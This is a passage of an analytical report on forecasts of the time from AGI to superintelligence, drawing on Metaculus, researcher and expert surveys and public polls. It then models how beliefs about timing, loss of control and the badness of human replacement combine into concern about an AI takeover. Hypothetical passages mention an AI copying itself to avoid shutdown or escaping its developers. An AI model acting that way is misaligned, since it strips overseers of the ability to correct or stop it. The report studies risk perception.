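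Better experiments could explain part of this difference. If AI's choices made each experiment 2.3 times as useful, as they did on TasteVal, the ninefold speed-up in labour at the top of Cotra's range would fall to about fourfold. But nobody has shown that the benchmark result carries over to Anthropic's much larger experiments. METR's estimate of overall progress may also be too high.

### Putting the measurements back into the models

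Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo had assumed that research taste doubles about every eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on TasteVal it has recently doubled every 4.6 points. With the faster rate, the share of runs in which taste alone caused ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of ASI before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

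They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that skill at choosing problems improves as quickly as skill at choosing experiments, and that results from a single chip hold for a leading lab's huge experiments. Even so, it shows how sensitive the model is, because one new measurement from eight tasks moved the arrival of superintelligence by more than a year and a half.

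Cunningham and colleagues left research taste out of their calculation. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it, acceleration became self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of values, provided that AI directed every experiment and the lab spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration was self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also took more than about 30% of the budget, it was not self-sustaining anywhere in the range.

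## Forecasts and surveys of the time from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasters can allow for things that models of AI progress leave out, such as wars, new laws and unforeseen technical problems. But surveys seldom ask how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence will be. Most ask when a single milestone will arrive, and someone who expects AGI in 2050 may still expect superintelligence in 2051.

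### A median of 28 months on Metaculus

The best-known forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In the second half of 2026, their median was 28.1 months from "weak AGI" to the first superintelligent AI. The user casens posed the question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, in December 2021.

| Date | Median gap in months | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
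|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12 to 142 | 283 |
| Mid-2025 | 29.9 | 8 to 120 | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 | 9 to 135 | 332 |
| Second half of 2026 | 28.1 | 8 to 117 | 357 |

The median forecast has fallen by a third since November 2024, though not steadily. The number of forecasters grew by a quarter over the same period, so some of the fall may come from newcomers rather than from earlier forecasters changing their minds.

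The spread of Metaculus forecasts is more informative than the median of about two years. In the latest figures, forecasters put a quarter of the probability on a gap of less than nine months and another quarter on nearly ten years or more. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance to a gap of over 50 years.

The question's starting point is well below AGI. To count as weak AGI, a single system has to pass four tests:

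- It passes a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges chat with it and try to tell whether it is human.
- It answers at least 90% of a set of questions that turn on what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It does as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US university entrance exam.
- It learns to explore all the rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

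An AI could do all this and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Developers would therefore spend some of the 28 months getting from weak AGI to AGI.

The end point also differs from ASI. Metaculus counts an AI as superintelligent if it can do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field, with up to seven days to learn a new task. The tasks include Nobel-worthy science and psychotherapy, but also cooking and professional sport, for which the AI may design robots. This standard is easier to meet than ASI in that the AI only has to equal the best humans, but harder in that it includes sport, which ASI doesn't require.

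A related question, Matthew_Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. In October 2025 the median forecast was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than for superintelligent AI in general, perhaps because forecasters think the physical tasks will take extra time. Only 240 people had answered, though, and their forecast was even more spread out, with its middle half running from 5 to 159 months.

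### AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers found much less confidence in a short gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 responses of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

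These answers suggest a median gap of between two and 30 years. The low probability given to two years is more striking because the starting point is a machine that beats human workers at every task. Such a machine is already past AGI, so less progress should remain before superintelligence.

The researchers read an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. This is consistent with the 10%, which was for a different outcome, superintelligence, over a shorter period of two years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion overall but considered it a substantial possibility.

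Researchers' estimates of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence had hardly changed in seven years. In 2016 they also gave a 10% chance that it would take two years or less, and a 50% chance that it would take 30 years or less. Yet between 2022 and 2023 they moved the date by which they saw an even chance of machines outdoing humans at every task from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT seems to have persuaded many researchers that human-level AI was closer, but not that superintelligence would follow it more quickly.

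The survey is now three years old. Katja Grace told AlexChalk, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (2025), that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, but they don't appear to have been published. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is more recent, but it reports interviews, so it can't show how common a view is. All but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it were the natural result of automating AI research. They differed widely on when it would happen and how fast it would be.

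Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Optimistic researchers might expect AGI early, but it is less clear whether their bias would lengthen or shorten their estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence.

### Forecasting panels and AI safety leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates for AGI. It reports the eighth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

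LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked for the probability that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. If this happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

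Someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%, and would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. So 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

The panel has been too cautious about recent progress. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of 3.1 hours. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI had also outpaced most panellists' short-term expectations on benchmarks in an earlier wave. These misses are a reason to distrust the late dates for AGI, but they don't show whether the panel would also overestimate the time from AGI to superintelligence.

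The LEAP questions closest to measuring the time from AGI to superintelligence are about a "rapid progress" scenario. Panellists were asked in the eighth wave to give a timeline for it. *Introducing LEAP* describes a scenario in which AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. It reports that experts, on average, gave rapid progress a 23% chance for 2030 and slow progress a 28% chance.

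A reader who checked the full report objected that this summary was inaccurate. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. A panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The figure is therefore a forecast of the panel's opinion, and only a loose guide to how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

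The experts also gave, on average, an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, the highest level on the institute's scale. Most of them evidently do not expect superintelligence to have transformed the world by then. They may think that AGI will arrive late, that superintelligence will take a long time to follow, or that its effects will spread slowly.

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. In February 2026, the median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and half of them chose a year between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

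Readers of the results objected that the summit had mostly invited people with similar views. People who think AGI is far off are also less likely to work in AI safety. But this selection may not explain the early date. National security practitioners, whose field doesn't select for people who expect AGI soon, gave 2032 as their median best guess in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

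The safety leaders were not asked about the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project is unusual in forecasting each stage separately, and its forecasters now expect the early stages sooner than they did before. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the project had published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

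The first stage can arrive earlier without the gap getting shorter. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time labs need to retrain a model before they can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland, however, expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because AI could also automate chip research and production. All these forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecaster who agreed with the project about the technology but expected governments to intervene would give later dates.

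Even these forecasters are very unsure when ASI will arrive. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey pointed out that in January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentile dates for ASI were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

### What company heads have said

Company heads tend to predict AGI and superintelligence separately, and they disagree about when AGI arrives. Brockman thinks it had arrived by September 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has predicted that it will start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, and the head of the Chinese company Baidu once said it was more than ten years away. OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. If Brockman and OpenAI are both right, the gap between AGI and superintelligence could end very soon or last almost seven years.

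Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is beyond AGI and perhaps short of superintelligence, so his prediction doesn't give a date for either.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts company leaders' claims with LEAP's 23%. The two groups do differ in mood, but LEAP's scenario is not superintelligence, and the 23% isn't quite a probability. Company leaders also know about models that outsiders have never seen, which is a reason to take their predictions more seriously than a panel's, but they have investors to impress, which is a reason to take them less seriously.

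### What the public expects

Many Americans expect superhuman AI fairly soon, but most do not think a rapid jump to it is very likely. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Of those surveyed, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

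Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) concludes that few people think expert-level AI will quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though respondents read before answering that many AI researchers believe the transition could happen "within months or even weeks". In the survey, expert-level AI performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. These terms are close to AGI and ASI, respectively.

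The "few" respondents who expected a quick transition from AGI to superintelligence were about a third of the sample. Bryson Gillette divided respondents into three groups by how many of 16 questions about AI's current abilities they answered correctly, and charted two outcomes for each group. One set of figures, 67%, 52% and 30%, averages 52% when weighted by group size. This matches the half of adults who thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm without proper safeguards. The other set averages 32%, so it must be for the quick transition.

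| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Share of adults | Quick transition very likely | Significant harm very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 42% | 67% |
| Moderate | 61% | 31% | 52% |
| Low | 15% | 20% | 30% |

People who knew more about AI's abilities were about twice as likely to expect a fast jump as those who knew least, and about twice as likely to expect harm. But the test may have produced some of this pattern. Its correct answers included the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes this has a reason to expect harm, whatever else they know about AI.

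The people who rate their own knowledge of AI highly are evidently not the same people who score high on the test of what AI does. Among those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 36% thought that technical limits or governments would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 23% of all adults and 15% of those who scored high on the test.

The public's forecast dates also seem to get later as time passes. In 2023, the AIMS median forecasts were two years to AGI and five to superintelligence, or about 2025 and 2028. Two years later, respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey still expected them in roughly two and five years. The samples and definitions differ, so this is only weak evidence, but many people may use "two years" to mean soon and "five years" to mean fairly soon.

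### The gap changes with the definition of AGI

The AIMS respondents expected both "human-level AI" and superintelligence in five years. The time they expected before superintelligence is therefore three years from AGI, but zero from human-level AI.

Specialists' definitions can differ just as much. The table lists where each source starts and stops counting.

| Source | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
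| Metaculus | Passes the four tests for weak AGI | Equals the best humans at any task, including physical ones |
| Bryson Gillette | Equals skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | Significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AI Futures Project | At least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
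| Grace and colleagues | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Is vastly better than humans in all professions |

Metaculus measures the time from weak AGI to an AI that equals the best humans at everything, while the AI Futures Project measures the time from that point to ASI. If each stage took two years, both could correctly report a gap of two years, even though getting from weak AGI to ASI would take four.

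Superintelligence could even arrive before AGI if the definition of AGI includes physical work. The safety leaders' definition covers 90% of all jobs, including those of builders and barbers. One respondent expected robots to be the limiting factor, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. If robots lag far enough behind, an AI could surpass every human scientist before it met this definition of AGI.

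Secrecy can also make the gap between AGI and superintelligence look shorter than it is. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected leading labs to keep their most capable models to themselves. If a lab built AGI in January 2028, announced it a year later and released a superintelligence in January 2030, the public would see a gap of one year instead of two.

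Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, declined to give his own answer to the Metaculus question when another reader of the safety leaders' survey asked for it, because he worried that it "might depend substantially on finicky details". He did say his views were similar to the AI Futures Model. His caution seems right. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when AI would be able to do all tasks and others when it would be able to do all occupations. The two events are almost the same, but the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

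### Two median dates do not give the median gap

When a survey has asked only for the dates of AGI and superintelligence, subtracting one median from the other can give a very wrong estimate of the gap respondents expect, even if they all use the same definitions, as an example with three imaginary forecasters shows.

| Forecaster | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
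| Ben | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Chloe | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2036 | 1 year |

Subtracting the median dates gives six years, although two of the three forecasters expect a gap of one year and none expects six. The median AGI date is Ben's and the median ASI date is Chloe's, so the subtraction mixes two people's forecasts. With other numbers, it can also give too short a gap. The three years between the public's median dates for expert-level and superhuman AI therefore don't measure the gap a typical American expects.

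Adding medians is no more reliable. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users gave September 2027 as their median date for weak AGI. Adding the median gap of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence gives January 2030. That is ten months before their median date for the first "general AI", which has to pass a harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. A superintelligent AI could do both, so it can't arrive before general AI does.

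The contradiction looked worse in October 2025, when Metaculus (2020) had a median of June 2033 for general AI and the same sum put superintelligence in the middle of 2030, about three years before general AI. A reader quoted in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* was confused by an earlier set of forecasts, which had general AI arriving in 2038 and superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. The reader was told that others had already pointed out the inconsistency at least twice.

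Adding Metaculus's median forecast of the time to weak AGI to its median forecast of the time from there to superintelligence will usually give too early a date for superintelligence, because both forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Suppose each step is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, and the length of the first doesn't affect the second. Each median is two years, which suggests a total of four. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is ten.

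The rest of the inconsistency probably comes from the forecasters. About 1,900 people have predicted the date of general AI but only 357 have predicted the gap, and forecasters don't have to check one answer against the other. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that crowds can forecast such things at all, because nobody has shown that their predictions are accurate over such long periods or for unprecedented events.

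A survey can ask directly what would follow a milestone, so that all respondents start from the same premise. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI would match top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They then estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast as in recent years. Eighteen people are too few to represent a profession, and tripling the pace of AI progress is not the same as reaching superintelligence.

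## How these beliefs change the sense of risk

A forecast of superintelligence alarms only people who expect it to go badly. Two people who agree that ASI will arrive in 2030 can differ greatly in how much they worry if one trusts humans to keep control of it, or would not much mind AI replacing humanity.

### Three judgements in one worry

Worry about an AI takeover combines judgements about timing, control and value. A simple model multiplies them:

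concern = (chance of ASI soon) × (chance that humans lose control if it comes) × (badness of replacement)

Badness ranges from 0 (replacement would be no loss) to 1 (nothing could be worse). For simplicity, the model treats every loss of control as ending in replacement. The four people below and their numbers are imaginary.

| Person | ASI soon | Loss of control | Badness | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
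| Worried | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Thinks ASI is distant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Finds replacement acceptable | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Trusts the safeguards | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |

Three of these people are equally calm, with a concern of 0.02, but different information would worry each of them. If a breakthrough made them all certain that ASI was coming soon, concern would rise to 0.20 for the person who had thought it distant, but only to 0.04 for the other two. If an AI escaped from its developers, the person who trusts the safeguards might raise their estimate of the chance of losing control to 0.6, which would bring their concern to 0.30. The person who accepts the case for a worthy successor would respond more to evidence about value. If they learned that AI systems feel nothing, they might raise badness to 1, which would bring their concern to 0.10.

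A single number can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and a decision-maker may need both figures. Suppose someone puts the chance of ASI soon anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chance of losing control anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. Even if they are sure that replacement would be terrible, their concern could be anything from 0.01 to 0.40.

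### American opinion in September 2026

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. A third poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

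Many of these people may not have an AI takeover in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus could threaten human survival without a superintelligence and without anyone losing control to a machine. The three-part model therefore leaves out fear of misuse, which someone can feel strongly even if they think ASI is a century away. Only some of the 73% who fear for human survival do so because of what AI might do by itself. The 33% doesn't measure how many, because respondents had to choose the greater concern and could have worried about both.

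The timing of the polls may have raised the figures, and some of the alarm could fade. Public First interviewed people between September 13 and 15, just after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down together and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". General pessimism seems more stable. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

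Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey of 1,000 registered US voters in which 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and 58% opposed companies building it. Distrust of AI companies' leaders may contribute to this pessimism, since 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in them. Yet about half of Politico's respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

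Such percentages are shares of people, not one person's probabilities, so it would be a mistake to multiply them together. A year earlier, 49% of US adults expected superhuman AI within five years. If that share still held and applied to the same voters, anywhere from 10% to 49% of them could have expected both superhuman AI within five years and little human control over it, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

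### Worry and priority

People can be sincerely worried about AI and still care more about other things. In a January 2026 Blue Rose Research survey of 8,559 people, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It may well rank higher after September's warnings.

Polls that ask people to rate an issue on its own give a different impression. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, so respondents were not simply calling everything important. But rating questions don't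 require people to choose between keeping AI under control and saving jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

Even when people worry about AI taking jobs, they are often worried for others. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose, 79% of respondents were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. Extinction would affect everyone, but it is harder to imagine than losing a job.

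A low ranking also doesn't prove that people consider the danger small. Voters may rank an issue low because they doubt that politicians can do anything about it, and the three-part model doesn't cover whether action would help. Or, like the participants in Coleman and colleagues' research, they may be willing to make extinction the top priority only if the risk reached about 30%. Some signs suggest that attitudes to AI are becoming more heated, if not yet more politically important. The share of Americans who told Rutgers University researchers that they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026.

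### Why forecasters and experts disagree

People who have studied the subject disagree far more widely than the public polls suggest. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project in 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. All 22 read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls.

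At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. A lack of effort or understanding does not explain why they barely converged, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

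The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly disagreed about whether something like AGI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's estimated risk of catastrophe by its estimated chance of such AI arriving roughly shows how dangerous the group thought the AI would be. The result is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Almost all of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after such AI arrived.

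Part of it was about the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

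The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects AI to match humans this century but not to displace them for another four centuries expects there to be a great deal of time to fix problems. These dates do not directly measure the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because a forecaster could expect superintelligence early and still expect humans to stay in charge of it.

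The comparison also depends on the definition of catastrophe. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A world run by AI, in which billions of people lived comfortably without any say, would not have counted as an existential catastrophe. The groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of disasters over a period of a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

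Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an evaluator such as METR finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about progress in alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI that visibly seeks power.

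*Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026) reaches similar conclusions from a very different source, the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. It uses language models to break these arguments down. For existential risk, the models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions. They then searched for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

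| Type of root disagreement | Share of roots | Expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes, such as whether other AI systems could contain a dangerous one | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Of the three parts of the model, these speakers mostly disagreed about timing and control, and seldom about how bad the outcome would be. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the risk is manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. One source of their dispute is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements follow from it.

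Guests on a popular podcast may be reluctant to admit that they would accept replacement, so the study could miss some disagreement about values. Of the value judgements the language models recorded, 42.5% were unstated, but the models could infer only what a speaker needed to assume for an argument to make sense. The finding is also limited to public debaters, and differences over values could matter more among AI developers or the general public.

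### How much risk people would accept

People's estimates of the danger don't show how much danger they would tolerate. Several sceptics in the project by Rosenberg and colleagues considered their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. In a population of 8.2 billion, a 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths. People whose estimates differ twentyfold can therefore still agree that governments should act.

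Surveys that ask the public for the highest acceptable risk of extinction are hard to find. The 30% threshold in the research by Coleman and colleagues concerns priority, not the risk that people would accept. Someone can refuse to ride in a car with a 5% chance of crashing without thinking that car safety is the country's most important issue.

Polls about slowing AI give indirect evidence, but the results depend on what else people can choose.

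| Poll | Choice offered | Support for stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% |

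In the Quinnipiac poll, another 47% chose to slow down, and the CBS News poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Evidently, many people who support a pause when it is the only restriction offered would prefer something milder. Taken literally, the Future of Life Institute question sets an extremely low limit on risk, since nobody can prove that a superintelligence is perfectly safe. Two-thirds of Americans probably did not mean it so strictly. Americans do seem willing to accept slower progress, since 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

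A direct question about acceptable risk would have to specify what people would get in return. A patient with an incurable disease might accept more risk for faster medical research than a healthy parent of young children would. Answers would also depend on whether the pollster reminded people what would be lost if humanity went extinct, given how much such reminders changed judgements in experiments by Schubert and colleagues.

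### Whether expected speed predicts concern

People who expect faster progress often expect more harm. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, those who knew most about AI's abilities were more likely than others to expect both a quick jump to superhuman AI and significant harm. Expecting a quick jump may have caused their concern, but these respondents may also have had less faith in safeguards.

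To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare people who expect different timing but agree about control and how bad replacement would be. One survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), partly separates these beliefs by asking for the probability that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two" and, separately, how serious extinction would be for society. But someone who answered 2% to the first question might have thought that ASI was unlikely to arrive in time, or that it would arrive and be safe. The sliders also started at 0% and "Negligible", which could have pulled hurried respondents towards low answers.

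The three-part model predicts that speed matters more to some people than to others. Suppose two people both put the chance of losing control at 0.2, but one puts badness at 1 and the other at 0.2. If the chance of ASI soon rises from 0.1 to 0.5, concern rises by 0.08 for the first person and by only 0.016 for the second. A study that reported only an average effect would understate how strongly speed affects people who dread replacement and overstate its effect on those who would accept it.

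Speed can also change beliefs about control. Suppose a person thinks humans would have a 10% chance of losing control if ASI came ten years after AGI, and a 30% chance if it came one year after. Shortening the gap from ten years to one then triples this person's estimate of the risk, even if ASI arrives on the same date. A researcher who compared only people with the same belief about control would miss this effect and might wrongly conclude that speed hardly matters. LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute suggests the effect is real, at least among experts, since the pace of progress affects whether safety measures can keep up.

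Politics probably also affects how risky people think AI is. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups had seen the same three years of AI progress. Conservatives may have paid less attention to it, but politics is a likelier explanation, because President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction. Also in September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

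In some countries, much of the public's calm about AI may still come from doubt that powerful AI is coming. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that many Swedes considered transformative developments unlikely, and warns that this could lead to too little investment in safety. People who said they knew more about AI were less likely to be sceptical. Education and gender made no significant difference to when people expected these developments.

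We do not yet know whether expectations about the speed of AI progress predict concern among people who otherwise agree. The forecasters' project comes closest to answering this, but its two groups disagreed about AI's goals and society's response as well as speed, and 22 people are too few to separate the effects of these disagreements.

### Experiments with dates and warnings

Experiments can change one belief at a time, at least in principle. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 (the date comes from ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three groups that read a forecast of job losses from "transformative AI". The three groups read the same kind of warning, with the date set at 2026, 2030 or 2060.

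According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines did not generally make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in views on policy. The university's news release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is a stronger claim than the abstract supports.

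The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the date. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more.

A bigger difficulty is that reading the forecasts did not meaningfully change participants' own estimates of when job losses would come. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to being told a date than of how they would respond if they believed it. It also concerned unemployment, and people might respond differently to an early date for superintelligence. Having less time to find faults makes losing control more likely, whereas a lost job is much the same loss in 2026 as in 2060.

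*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. It tested the common complaint that talk of doomsday makes people forget about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Three online experiments compared different ways of presenting AI's risks to over 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation. The experiments averaged several thousand people each, so a large drop in concern about present harms would have been hard to miss.

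Participants still cared more about the present. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over doom. That fits the low ranking of AI extinction among the public's worries, and it means that a warning can raise concern without making extinction people's main worry.

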